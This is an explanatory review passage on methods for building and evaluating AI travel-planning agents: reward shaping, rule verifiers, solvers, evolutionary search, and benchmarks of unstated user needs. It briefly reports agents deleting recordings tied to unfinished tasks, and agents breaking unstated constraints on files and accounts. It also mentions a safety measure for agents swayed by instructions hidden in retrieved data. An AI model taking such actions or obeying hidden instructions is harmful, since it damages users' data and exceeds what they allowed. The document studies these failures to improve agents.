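Here *η* measures how well the plan follows the rules, from 0 to 1. Half of it comes from two feasibility checks, which require every item to be in the database and all details to be present. The other half comes from four rationality checks, which cover repeated restaurants, repeated attractions, visit length and opening hours. The gate is nearly zero when *η* is well below 0.75 and close to one when *η* is well above it, so preferences have little effect until the plan follows most of the rules.

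Wang and colleagues compared this reward with a plain sum of the two scores, using the TripTailor benchmark. They also tried refining the plans with an untrained model. The last column shows how often a Gemini-3-Pro judge rated a plan at least as high as a real itinerary for personal quality.

| Plan (%) | Passes every rationality check | Final pass rate | Matches or beats the real itinerary |
|---|---|---|---|
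| Draft before refinement | 89.4 | 55.4 | 24.1 |
| Refined without training | 81.3 | 47.1 | 29.0 |
| Refined after training on the plain sum | 67.9 | 47.5 | 29.3 |
| Refined after training on the gated reward | 88.7 | 56.1 | 30.2 |

All three kinds of refinement raised the judge's score by about five or six points, but they differed mainly in how much they lowered rationality. Training on the plain sum lowered it by 21.5 points, while training on the gated reward lowered it by 0.7 points, or about five plans out of 703. Refinement without training also made the plans more personal and less rational, much like the shift Yuan and colleagues reported.

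However, the rationality score in this table includes the user's budget, which is a stated preference, so the budget could account for some of the decline. Wang and colleagues also report only one result for each reward, and results can vary a lot between training runs.

The gate is less strict than it sounds. With Wang and colleagues' settings, it opens as follows:

| Checks that the plan fails | η | Gate |
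|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.9% |
| One rationality check | 0.875 | 97% |
| One feasibility check, or two rationality checks | 0.75 | 50% |
| One of each | 0.625 | 3% |

A plan that repeats one restaurant loses 0.25 from the first part of the reward and about 3% of its soft score. If the repeat raises the soft score from 1.5 to 2, the total reward rises from 3.50 to 3.69. The model can therefore still gain by breaking a rule to satisfy a preference. A second failed rationality check lowers the reward much more, because it reduces the gate to about half. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 would reduce the gate to about 11% after a single failed rationality check, but also to 80% for a perfect plan.

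The size of the improvement is somewhat puzzling, because the gated reward is almost the same as the plain sum after a single failed rationality check. Perhaps the model trained on the plain sum went through stages in which its plans broke several rules at once, and the gate prevented this. Results for each rule during training would help show whether this happened.

The budget score can rank a plan that exceeds the user's limit above one that meets it. The score equals the share of the budget that the plan spends, up to the limit, and falls gradually beyond it. For the Myrtle Beach trip, where the limit is $1,400, a $900 plan would score 0.64 and a $1,540 plan 0.90. A gate that protects commonsense rules doesn't protect a stated limit if the developer treats that limit as a soft preference.

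### Rewards for partial and complete success

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, compared four rewards on TravelPlanner, with agents that did their own searching:

- *Sum* adds the scores for both kinds of requirement, with partial credit for individual checks.
- *Macro* gives credit only for passing all commonsense rules, all hard constraints or both.
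- *Success* gives credit only to a plan that passes everything.
- *Curriculum* starts with Sum and moves to Success during training.

These are the results for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on the 1,000 test requests. The first row is for the same models after training on successful examples but before reinforcement learning.

| Reward (%) | 3B, commonsense macro | 3B, hard macro | 3B, final | 7B, commonsense macro | 7B, hard macro | 7B, final |
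|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 20.0 | 12.2 | 33.1 | 31.3 | 19.7 |
| Sum | 82.5 | 47.6 | 47.0 | 87.4 | 66.5 | 62.8 |
| Macro | 79.6 | 52.3 | 48.2 | 89.8 | 60.0 | 58.9 |
| Success | 76.1 | 47.7 | 46.6 | 78.3 | 64.0 | 60.9 |
| Curriculum | 83.0 | 51.0 | 49.9 | 85.1 | 60.4 | 57.0 |

Every reward greatly improved both scores, so training on both kinds of requirement doesn't force the agent to give up one for the other. The choice between rewards had smaller and less consistent effects. Moving from Sum to Macro lowered the 3B model's commonsense score and raised its hard-constraint score, but did the reverse for the 7B model. Each combination had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

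Success is the strictest of the four, because a plan with any violation gets zero reward. Yet it produced the lowest commonsense score at both sizes. Wu and colleagues argue that feedback on the outcome alone is not enough for such long tasks. A plan that breaks one rule gets the same zero as a plan that breaks six, so the reward doesn't reflect how close the model is to a valid plan. This suggests giving partial credit while the model is learning and applying strict limits when choosing which plan to show the user.

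Partial credit can give one kind of requirement more weight than the other without the developer intending it. Suppose the budget is the only hard constraint. Under Sum, a plan that stays within budget but repeats a restaurant scores 2.875, while a plan that follows all eight rules but exceeds the budget scores 2. The user's stated preference counts for more because it is one check out of one, while the restaurant rule is one out of eight. With four hard constraints, a plan that follows all eight rules but misses one constraint scores 2.75, so the difference almost disappears. The results show no obvious bias of this kind, perhaps because most requests have at least one plan that satisfies everything.

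The choice of training requests had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues trained the 3B model with the Curriculum reward on 1,000 requests of one difficulty level or a mixture:

| Training requests (%) | Commonsense macro | Hard macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 79.7 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| Medium only | 69.2 | 49.0 | 41.1 |
| Hard only | 48.4 | 47.2 | 25.9 |
| Mixed | 83.0 | 51.0 | 49.9 |

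Training only on requests with many stated preferences produced about the same hard-constraint score as training on easy requests, but a commonsense score 31 points lower. Wu and colleagues explain that the model so rarely succeeded on the harder requests that it received too little reward to learn even the basic rules. An agent can thus fail to learn commonsense rules because of its training data, even when the reward covers every rule.

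Training with the Sum reward also lowered the 7B model's average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks, from 41.9% before reinforcement learning to 36.7%. None of the rewards measured question answering, but accuracy after training with the Macro reward was 42.9%, so the omission alone does not explain the drop. Wu and colleagues think the more detailed Sum reward made the model fit TravelPlanner too closely. A developer should therefore also test a trained agent on tasks outside its reward.

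### Learning from labelled mistakes

A model can also learn from bad plans without a formula that assigns a penalty to each violation. Chen and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a method called *feedback-aware fine-tuning*. They had a model write varied plans for TravelPlanner's training requests and ran the benchmark's script on each one. They then trained Llama-3-8B on both good and bad plans, each paired with the script's comments on what was right or wrong. When they asked the trained model for a new plan, they included in the prompt the comments that a perfect plan would receive.

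| Llama-3-8B (%) | Delivery | Commonsense micro | Commonsense macro | Hard micro | Hard macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 97.8 | 64.2 | 11.1 | 12.4 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Feedback-aware fine-tuning | 98.9 | 81.7 | 28.9 | 36.9 | 15.0 | 8.3 |

Scores for both commonsense rules and user preferences rose, and the delivery rate changed too little to explain the increases. The goal is a plan that satisfies every rule and preference, so the developer never has to decide how much weight to give one against the other.

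The comparison doesn't show how much the comments contributed. Feedback-aware training used 14,800 examples, while ordinary fine-tuning apparently used only the 45 human-written plans in the training set. Training on the same 14,800 plans without comments, or on only the successful ones, would separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra data. The scores are also far below those of current systems.

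### Keeping several candidates until the end

A developer can postpone choosing the weights. One plan *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Plan A dominates a plan that follows seven rules and meets three wishes, so the agent can discard the weaker plan whatever the user's priorities are. Neither Plan A nor Plan B dominates the other, so the agent keeps both and chooses later.

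*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a search method built on this principle. The agent first completes the task with its usual instructions. A model then examines the result and writes new instructions to improve one objective at a time. After seven complete runs, the method removes any candidate that is worse than the first run on task performance or safety. It picks from the rest using a fixed order of priorities.

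The three objectives are task performance, trajectory quality and safety. Trajectory quality measures how well the agent used its tools and whether its searches support what is in the plan. Safety measures whether the agent was influenced by instructions hidden in the data it retrieved. These are the results for Gemma-4-31B on TravelPlanner's validation requests:

| Method | Task performance | Trajectory quality | Safety risk (lower is better) |
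|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.748 | 0.962 | 0.304 |
| Best of seven independent runs | 0.816 | 0.967 | 0.280 |
| Search with an equally weighted sum | 0.792 | 0.972 | 0.207 |
| MOAE, balanced choice | 0.844 | 0.974 | 0.208 |
| MOAE, best candidate for the task | 0.871 | 0.983 | 0.247 |
| MOAE, safest candidate | 0.650 | 0.913 | 0.063 |

The last three rows come from the same sets of seven runs, so a developer can change the priorities without searching again. With a weighted sum, the search depends on the weights. When Jiang and colleagues raised the weight on safety from a third to a half, risk fell from 0.207 to 0.142 and task performance fell from 0.792 to 0.742.

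MOAE's gains came more from its targeted changes to the instructions than from keeping all the non-dominated candidates. The full method improved task performance over a single run by 0.096. The improvement fell to 0.044 without the targeted changes, but only to 0.087 without keeping all the non-dominated candidates. MOAE uses about 397,000 tokens per request, compared with 57,000 for a single run.

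MOAE doesn't test whether an agent trades commonsense rules for preferences, because its task score combines them. The score is a weighted share of all the constraints a plan satisfies, whether the user stated them or not. The method can therefore keep candidates with different levels of safety while still letting a cheaper dinner make up for a missing bed in the task score. Jiang and colleagues' adaptation of EvoAgent raised the task score for all three models they tested, but for the same reason the increase is not evidence for or against Yuan and colleagues' claim.

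A developer could adapt the method by using the commonsense score and the preference score as separate objectives. The method would then keep both plan A and plan B, and its final step could remove plans that break a feasibility rule before comparing the wishes that the remaining plans meet. If the user did not mind plan B's repeated restaurant, the agent would still have plan B.

### When a strict rule is wrong

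A strict limit enforces a mistaken rule as firmly as a correct one. Under a weighted sum, the value of the wishes a user loses to a mistaken rule can't exceed the rule's penalty. Under a limit, the user can lose every wish that conflicts with the rule, and may never see the plan they would have preferred. If the two rules that plan B breaks don't apply to this traveller, choosing plan A gives up two wishes without any benefit.

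TourPlanner's prompts contain several rules that many travellers would reject. They exclude breakfast, forbid idle gaps of more than an hour, and require the model to replace goals such as "relax" with purposeful activities. In a sample request from these prompts, the user wants a moderate pace with "some downtime", but the sample requirements summary omits the downtime. Later prompts include the whole request, so the agent may still account for the downtime, but it then conflicts with a rule that the prompt labels as hard. This closely resembles the 12-hour example, except that the developer has written the neglect of rest into the rules.

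To decide whether a rule should be a limit, a developer can estimate the expected harm from breaking it:

```
expected harm  =  chance that the rule applies  ×  harm if it does
```

If a host enforces the minimum stay 95% of the time and a cancelled room would cost the traveller $400, the expected harm of breaking the rule is $380, far more than a cheaper room is likely to save. If 70% of travellers dislike repeating a restaurant and would pay $10 to avoid it, the expected harm is $7, so a second dinner at the same restaurant would be worth suggesting if it saved $15. The numbers will be rough, but a limit makes sense only when the expected harm exceeds any gain the agent could plausibly find.

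Where the developer enforces a rule also affects how easily a user can waive it. A program that selects the final plan can skip a rule for one user as soon as that user waives it, whereas a reward trains the rule into the model. If the reward penalises every repeated restaurant and users never ask for repeats in the training requests, the model may keep avoiding them when a user wants dinner at Exotic India every night. Training therefore needs some requests in which the user waives a rule like this, with a reward that skips the corresponding check.

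## Checking plans against written rules

A developer can enforce a rule without retraining the model by writing the rule as a program and running it on every draft plan. A *verifier* is a program or model that checks a plan against rules and reports violations. Two systems that build written rules into the planning process pass more than 95% of the tasks in the TravelPlanner benchmark, partly because they enforce the same rules that the benchmark uses for scoring.

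### The minimum-stay rule as a program

In words, the rule is that a traveller must spend at least as many consecutive nights in a room as its listing requires. Before writing the check, the developer has to settle what this sentence leaves open. Two nights in the same room with a night elsewhere between them should probably count as two short stays, because the host would see two bookings. A room without a listing can't pass or fail, so the program should report that it could not check it. Here is one way to write the rule in Python:

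```python
from itertools import groupby

def check_minimum_stay(plan, listings):
    problems = []
    rooms = [day["accommodation"] for day in plan]
    for room, nights in groupby(rooms):
        booked = len(list(nights))
        if room == "-":          # no room; another check covers this
            continue
        if room not in listings:
            problems.append(f"Could not check {room}: no listing.")
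            continue
        required = listings[room]["minimum nights"]
        if booked < required:
            problems.append(
                f"{room} requires {required} nights, but the plan "
                f"has {booked}. Stay longer or choose another room.")
    return problems
```

The `groupby` function groups consecutive nights in the same room. Because the program reads the whole plan, it would catch HiMAP-Travel's mistake in Charlotte, where two planners booked different rooms for consecutive nights.

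*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a similar check on the Myrtle Beach trip, without the request about pets. GPT-4o-mini chose the Cozy Brooklyn Room and got an error message for breaking the minimum-nights rule. The message didn't include the required number of nights, so the model had to look it up again. The paper doesn't print the corrected plan. For the same request, Choi and colleagues' system ATLAS first recorded that the room's minimum stay could be at most two nights, then booked a room called Yellow submarine for both nights.

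Lee and colleagues use more detailed feedback. In one of their examples, two people travel from South Bend to Atlanta for three days, and the draft plan has a room for only the first of the two nights. The feedback points out the missing night and the room's two-night minimum, which the plan doesn't meet, and suggests staying longer or choosing another room. The revised plan keeps the room for both nights, which fixes both problems, but it also changes several meals that the feedback had not criticised. Such changes could break a rule that the draft followed, so a developer has to rerun every check after each revision.

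A language model can help write the checks. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4-Turbo the purpose of each check, the structure of a plan and the available data in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*. The programs GPT-4-Turbo wrote usually needed only small corrections to work as well as the benchmark's own checks. The paper lists eight such programs, but none for minimum stays. A developer who has no existing program to compare against needs test plans with known answers, such as a stay of exactly the minimum length, one a night too short and one interrupted by a night elsewhere.

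### A model proposes and verifiers criticise

LLM-Modulo is a design in which a language model writes plans and a set of verifiers, called critics, comments on them. Gundawar and colleagues tested it on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests in sole-planning mode, with the benchmark's scoring rules as verifiers:

1. The model writes a plan, and a model converts it into a structured format.
2. A format verifier looks for unreadable or missing fields. The other verifiers run only if it finds none.
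3. The other verifiers check the commonsense rules and hard constraints.
4. A controller adds all their comments to the prompt, and the model tries again.
5. The loop stops when every verifier approves the plan, or after ten rounds.

With GPT-4-Turbo, the final pass rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, or from 8 plans to 37. (The paper's appendix lists an older version of GPT-4 instead.) The macro pass rate rose by 15 percentage points for both commonsense rules and hard constraints.

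In the later paper, Gundawar and colleagues say the design guarantees correct output because a plan must satisfy every verifier, but this guarantee covers only plans that the verifiers approve. The first study had a delivery rate of 100%, so the score evidently includes final drafts that still had violations when the rounds ran out. A deployed agent should withhold such a draft or tell the user what is wrong with it.

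Newer models did only slightly better with the same ten rounds. GPT-4o reached 23.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25.0%. GPT-4o improved much more when the program removed a room from the next prompt's data after a verifier rejected it for its type, house rules or minimum stay. For example, a studio with a seven-night minimum can never suit a five-night stay, so the model doesn't need to see it again. Removing these rooms raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 21.1% to 36.1% but hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's. The 21.1% comes from a second run of the basic design, and its difference from 23.9% shows that pass rates can vary by about three points without any change to the method.

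### A solver builds the plan

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, use the language model as a translator. It turns the request into a list of steps in ordinary language, then turns each step into code. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formal conditions, then chooses the flights, rooms and restaurants. For a two-night trip with a pet, the conditions would include:

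```
nights = 2
nights >= minimum_stay[room]
accepts_pets[room] = true
total_cost <= 1400
```

A critic rejects an unsuitable room after the model has chosen it, whereas the solver never puts that room in a finished plan. The solver will find a valid plan if one exists, the code is correct, and there is enough time. Hao and colleagues gave the model three worked examples of how to express TravelPlanner's rules.

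With Claude 3 Opus, this method passed 93.9% of the 1,000 test tasks. With GPT-4, it passed 90.2%, or 97.0% when GPT-4 first extracted the details of the request into a structured form. On the validation set, a request cost an average of $0.74 with GPT-4 and took about four minutes. Writing the code took most of that time, and the solver took 38 seconds. Across the validation and test sets, 1.3% of requests ran past the 30-minute limit.

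Weak translation mostly led to missing plans rather than incorrect ones. Mistral-Large delivered a plan for only 69.9% of the test tasks, but 97% of those plans were correct. A developer can see that a plan is missing and try another method.

The solver can also prove that no plan satisfies all the conditions and identify a set of them that conflict. The agent can then suggest changing the request instead of breaking a commonsense rule without telling the user. In one example, no flight connected St. Petersburg with Rockford, so the model looked up other destinations and suggested one to the user. Hao and colleagues tested this on 39 impossible requests for international trips, with simulated users who either accepted any suggestion or refused to change one thing. On average, the system found a workable version of the request within ten rounds in 78.6% of cases, compared with 25.2% when the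 model made suggestions without the solver. The rate was lowest, at 59.0%, for users who refused to change their budget.

### An evolutionary search with a scoring program

Mind Evolution, a method by Lee and colleagues, improves many candidate plans in parallel. Like EvoAgent, it combines and revises earlier results, but it evolves plans instead of agents, and a program scores each plan.

1. The model writes five plans and revises each one three times, which gives a first population of 20.
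2. The program subtracts points for every broken rule or unmet preference and writes a comment on each.
3. The search picks up to five plans as parents. Higher scores make a plan more likely to be picked, but weaker ones still have a chance.
4. The model plays a critic who analyses the parents and the comments, then an author who writes a better plan.
5. Four populations develop separately, exchange good plans and periodically replace the weakest populations.
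6. The search stops at the first plan that passes everything, or after ten generations and at most 800 plans.

Lee and colleagues compared it with simpler searches that use the same program. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on the validation set, with prices from October 2024:

| Method | Final pass rate | Average model calls | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 5.6% | 1 | $0.001 |
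| Up to 800 independent drafts | 55.6% | 472 | $0.47 |
| Ten drafts, each revised for up to 80 turns | 82.8% | 280 | $2.75 |
| Mind Evolution | 95.6% | 174 | $0.29 |

Independent drafts did poorly even though the program could pick out a correct one. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the request doesn't include the commonsense rules, and a model that is never given the comments can't learn them. However, their prompt includes several of the rules and a question about whether the model has respected minimum stays.

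The three designs treat a room with too long a minimum stay differently:

| Design and model | What happens to the room | Final pass rate | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Modulo, GPT-4-Turbo | A verifier rejects the plan and the model tries again | 20.6% (validation) | Up to ten rounds, no price given |
| Solver, GPT-4 with structured request | The solver leaves it out | 97.0% (test) | $0.74 |
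| Mind Evolution, Gemini 1.5 Flash | The plan loses points and the model gets a comment | 95.2% (test) | $0.28 |

The designs in the table were tested with different models, so the table isn't a fair ranking of them. Hao and colleagues report that LLM-Modulo passes 65% of the tasks with o1-preview, a reasoning model that passes only 10% by itself.

### Whether checked revisions still lose common sense

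Unlike EvoAgent, Mind Evolution can go through hundreds of plans for one request and still usually deliver one that follows every rule. Many iterations therefore need not make the final plan break more commonsense rules, as long as a program checks each plan against those rules.

This is partly because the search stops at the first plan that passes, so a later revision can't make it fail. In EvoAgent, each merged plan replaces the last, so a passing plan can be lost. In a version of Mind Evolution that already used scores to select plans, showing the model the comments as well raised the pass rate from 76.1% to 91.1%.

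Individual revisions can still do harm. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the second round of feedback from the rules made more plans worse than it improved. Gundawar and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo give a rough idea of how the choice of checks affects the drafts:

| Checks in the loop (%) | Commonsense micro | Commonsense macro | Hard micro | Hard macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
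| Format only | 61.3 | 4.4 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Hard constraints | 61.3 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Commonsense rules | 67.9 | 16.7 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| All | 59.8 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

Checking only hard constraints didn't lower the commonsense scores, which is evidence against the idea that a model does worse on rules the feedback leaves out. But adding the other checks to the commonsense ones lowered the commonsense micro rate by about eight points. Missing plans explain only about one of those points, because the delivery rate was still 97.8%. The longer list of comments may have been too much for this old model. The full set of checks was still the better choice, because nine plans passed everything, up from five.

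A developer can protect common sense in an ordinary revision loop by refusing to replace a plan with a worse one:

```
best = first draft
repeat up to ten times:
    if best has no violations: return best
    draft = revision of best, based on its violations
    if draft breaks fewer feasibility rules than best,
       or breaks equally many and has fewer other violations:
           best = draft
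return best and a list of its remaining violations
```

"Other violations" means broken customs and unmet preferences. The loop can get stuck if fixing one problem requires making the plan temporarily worse, such as by changing the city before finding a new room. Keeping several candidate plans, as Mind Evolution does, reduces that risk.

### Agents that collect their own rules

ATLAS builds its list of rules as it works, rather than starting with a complete one. In TravelPlanner's two-stage mode, one ATLAS agent searches for information, and a second, the Constraint Manager, lists the rules it finds in the request and the search results or infers from common sense. A planner writes a plan, and a checker compares it with the list. The checker can approve the plan, send it back with comments or decide that no valid plan is possible with the available information. In the last case, another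 agent suggests what to search for next.

For a trip from Pittsburgh to Baltimore, the first search found a driving route to Baltimore but no way back. The checker reported that the return journey was missing, rather than asking for another plan. The agent then searched for flights in both directions, and the next plan used them.

With Gemini-2.5-Pro, ATLAS passed 44.4% of the validation tasks, while the best of the other methods that Choi and colleagues tested passed 23.3%. On the test set, it passed 35.0%. Failures on minimum stays fell from 33 for a version without the checker and repeated searches to 4 for the full system. The median run took about four minutes for a three-day trip and eight for a longer one. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 6 and 15 minutes.)

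Choi and colleagues also varied the number of checks after a single search, which gives a small test of the central claim on a newer model:

| Maximum checks (%) | Commonsense micro | Commonsense macro | Hard micro | Hard macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4 | 26.1 | 47.1 | 38.9 | 17.8 |
| 1 | 85.4 | 42.2 | 64.8 | 53.3 | 29.4 |
| 3 | 84.8 | 40.0 | 73.8 | 61.7 | 31.1 |
| 5 | 84.7 | 40.0 | 68.3 | 58.9 | 32.2 |

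The first check improved all the scores. Going from one check to three raised the hard-constraint scores further but slightly lowered the commonsense ones, as Yuan and colleagues reported for EvoAgent. The drop was only nine of 1,440 individual rule tests, which could easily be chance. Commonsense scores may have stopped improving after the first check because the checker's list was missing some of the commonsense rules.

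The Myrtle Beach example supports this explanation. The Constraint Manager listed ten rules, including the minimum stay and the return to Washington, but none against repeating a restaurant, though the plan happened not to repeat one. Over the whole validation set, repeated restaurants and conflicting transport were the most common remaining errors. When Choi and colleagues gave the Constraint Manager the rules on both, the final pass rate rose from 44.4% to 59.4%. The commonsense macro rate rose by 22 points, while the hard macro rate fell by three points, or six plans. With Claude Sonnet 4, both macro rates rose.

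The model failed to guess two rules that many travellers would not insist on. One is the custom of not having dinner at the same place twice, and the other assumes that the car has to come home. An agent can infer that a trip needs a return journey, but it can't infer whether repeat dinners should be forbidden, so a developer has to decide that.

### Checks between steps

Verifiers in these systems usually judge a complete plan. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) instead writes the rules into a deterministic workflow, a program that always runs its steps in the prescribed order and calls the language model only for limited tasks. A developer could then require the minimum-stay check to run before any booking, and the model couldn't skip it.

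Jeong and colleagues' State-Centric Decision Process has the agent certify that each condition holds before continuing, and it greatly outscored a plain agent on the same model. For a hotel booking, the agent might have to confirm the dates and the minimum stay before it moves on to restaurants. This catches a mistake before other choices depend on it, but some rules can't be checked early. An agent doesn't know whether a room fits the budget until it knows the price of the flights, so the complete plan still needs a final check.

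### Plans that pass and are still poor

A verifier checks only the rules that someone wrote, and some of the published example plans are odd. Hao and colleagues publish a five-day trip for three people from Atlanta to Minnesota. On the first day, the group spends 16 hours and 26 minutes in a taxi to Minneapolis, then visits a sculpture garden and has dinner. On the last day, they have breakfast and lunch in St. Cloud, then take a taxi for over 17 hours and get home the next morning. The taxis cost $3,845 of the group's $7,900 budget.

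Lee and colleagues mark a plan for a trip to Albany as correct even though the traveller would have to visit a statue before dawn to catch a 5:05 a.m. flight home.

TravelPlanner has no rule against either plan, so a better search or a stronger solver wouldn't rule them out. A developer could add a check that uses the times already in the plan to test whether each day's journeys, visits and meals fit into waking hours. Someone has to notice a problem before adding a check for it, and meeting needs that nobody has written down requires other methods.

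The high scores also reflect how closely these systems follow the benchmark. LLM-Modulo uses the benchmark's scoring rules as verifiers, and Mind Evolution's program is a modified version of the benchmark's scoring code. Hao and colleagues built the same rules into their worked examples. Choi and colleagues object that this approach requires knowing the rules in advance, which an agent often doesn't in practice. A company that writes its own rules knows them, but its list will be less complete than a benchmark's, which by definition includes every scored rule.

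An evaluator could estimate how a system handles rules that its developer forgot by leaving two of the eight commonsense rules out of the prompts and verifiers, then scoring the plans on those two. The GPT-3.5-Turbo results suggest that verifiers may not improve compliance with rules they don't check. When only the hard constraints had verifiers, the commonsense scores were the same as with format checks alone.

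### New tasks and live data

In new domains, how much a verifier helps depends on how well the model can propose plans worth checking, because a verifier can reject bad plans indefinitely without the model ever finding a good one. Blocks World is a classic planning problem about stacking blocks. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) report in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a language model with an external verifier solved 82% of such problems within 15 rounds. It solved about 10% on a version that disguises the problem.

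The later study by Gundawar and colleagues shows a similar contrast in scheduling. With up to ten rounds of feedback, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 56.1% to 83.3% for finding a meeting time and from 3.4% to 40.0% for arranging trips through several cities. It solved only 6 of the 200 hardest trips, which had ten cities.

The weak point in using a solver is the model's translation of the problem into code. When Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase their prompts, GPT-4's pass rate on the validation set fell from 93.3% to 86.7%. They also tried four new kinds of problem with 25 cases each, giving the model one travel example and a short description of the new task. The system found the best solution in 89% of cases on average. In one task, it had to choose blocks with the highest total score without using any block twice. The description included the rule against reuse, but in two cases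 the model left it out of the code, and the solver picked the same high-scoring blocks repeatedly. A solver will break a missing rule whenever doing so improves the result, so a developer should also run an independent check on its output.

Choi and colleagues tested ATLAS on live data by replacing TravelPlanner's database with Google Search and moving the trips to dates shortly after the experiment in August 2025. After each plan, they told the agent which constraints it had violated and let it try again. The table shows the final pass rates:

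| System | First plan | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3.9% | 17.2% | 27.2% |
| Agent that alternates reasoning and searches | 21.1% | 51.7% | 58.9% |
| ATLAS | 26.1% | 69.4% | 83.9% |

The share of ATLAS's plans with no invented details, as judged by a model with its own search tool, rose from 76.1% to 92.2%. The test shows that ATLAS makes good use of accurate criticism, without which only about a quarter of the plans passed. But real users would have to find the violations themselves, and they may not notice a missing bed or an impossible route until they travel.

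The live test also left out room types and house rules, because ordinary search results rarely include them. House rules determine whether a room accepts pets, which the Myrtle Beach traveller called vital. A verifier for live data therefore needs a third result, besides pass and fail, for missing information. If the agent can't find out whether a room accepts pets, it should ask the host before booking or tell the user that it couldn't confirm this.

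## Finding out what the user has left unsaid

A planning agent has four ways of dealing with requirements that nobody has written down, and all of them would help on the Myrtle Beach trip:

- It can infer the requirement. Someone who goes away for three days wants to come home.
- It can look for it. The room's listing gives the minimum stay.
- It can ask. Only the user knows how big the pet is.
- It can show a draft. The user may not know whether a room on the beach is worth another $80 until they see what the money buys.

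Most experiments on these methods use phone settings or computer work instead of travel. They are good evidence of how agents tend to behave, but a developer can't use them to predict how many trips will go wrong.

### Requirements that the agent could have looked up

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) contains 205 requests for an assistant on a simulated iPhone. Each request leaves out something important. The agent can't ask questions, but it can find the missing information by checking the phone's settings, calendar or files. One language model simulates the phone from a written specification, and another checks the result against a list of criteria.

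In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to turn on Mono Audio, so that both earbuds play the full sound, and centre the left-right balance, which is set far to the right. Turning on Mono Audio pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to restart it. Across 11 models, 89% turned on Mono Audio but only 11% also centred the balance.

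The requests fall into four categories: implicit reasoning, catastrophic risk, privacy, and accessibility. Implicit reasoning covers goals that the agent can infer from the situation. For example, someone who silences their phone at a medical appointment still needs to receive emergency calls. Catastrophic risk includes actions such as deleting files that have no backup. An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion.

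GPT-5.2-pro had the best pass rate of the 16 models in the original study, at 48.3%. Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* leaderboard, which the two researchers' employer runs, adds newer ones:

| Pass rate (%) | All | Implicit reasoning | Catastrophic risk | Privacy | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 53.2 | 50.0 | 53.6 | 58.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 42.4 |
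| Claude Opus 4.7, high effort | 45.9 | 38.6 | 55.4 | 52.2 | 36.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43.9 | 42.9 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3 | 31.4 | 32.1 | 21.7 | 18.2 |

The overall rates have margins of error of six or seven points, so the order of the top models is uncertain. The leaderboard doesn't include any GPT-6 model. The scores also come from hard cases, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed.

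In the original study, extra reasoning changed pass rates by only −3.4 to +1.5 points. Successful agents checked the current settings before changing anything and confirmed afterwards that the change had worked. In one of Labelbox's examples, a user asks the agent to delete old interview recordings. Four are past their retention date, but two of those belong to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. Gemini 3 Flash, which passed only 30.2% of scenarios overall, checked Reminders and kept those two. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 deleted all four based on date.

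A travel-planning agent that reads a listing only for its price may miss needs the user left unsaid. It can't look up everything, though, so it needs a way to decide when to stop. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had a model estimate the gap between the literal question and what the user probably needs. For instance, someone who asks where a colleague is may want to know if she is free to talk. The larger the gap, the more look-ups the agent could make, up to five. This slightly improved how well answers covered unstated needs. On plain factual questions, the agent made 82% fewer look-ups than one that always used every tool, but it was also less accurate.

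### Missing goals and missing constraints

When an agent doesn't know what the user wants, it will often get stuck and the user will notice, but it can finish a task without knowing what the user would object to. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, measured this difference on 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory. They wrote a complete version of each task and six versions with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraints. They ran five models in four *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

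| Version of the task (%) | Finished | Obeyed the constraints | Both | Estimated gain in "both" from asking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 6.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 24.1 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 9.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 3.1 |
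| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When the constraints were left out of the instructions, the agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but they broke at least one constraint in every task they finished. This result exaggerates the agents' lack of common sense, because some constraints banned the use of particular files or accounts that the benchmark's tools gave access to. A person who hadn't been told about the ban might have used them too.

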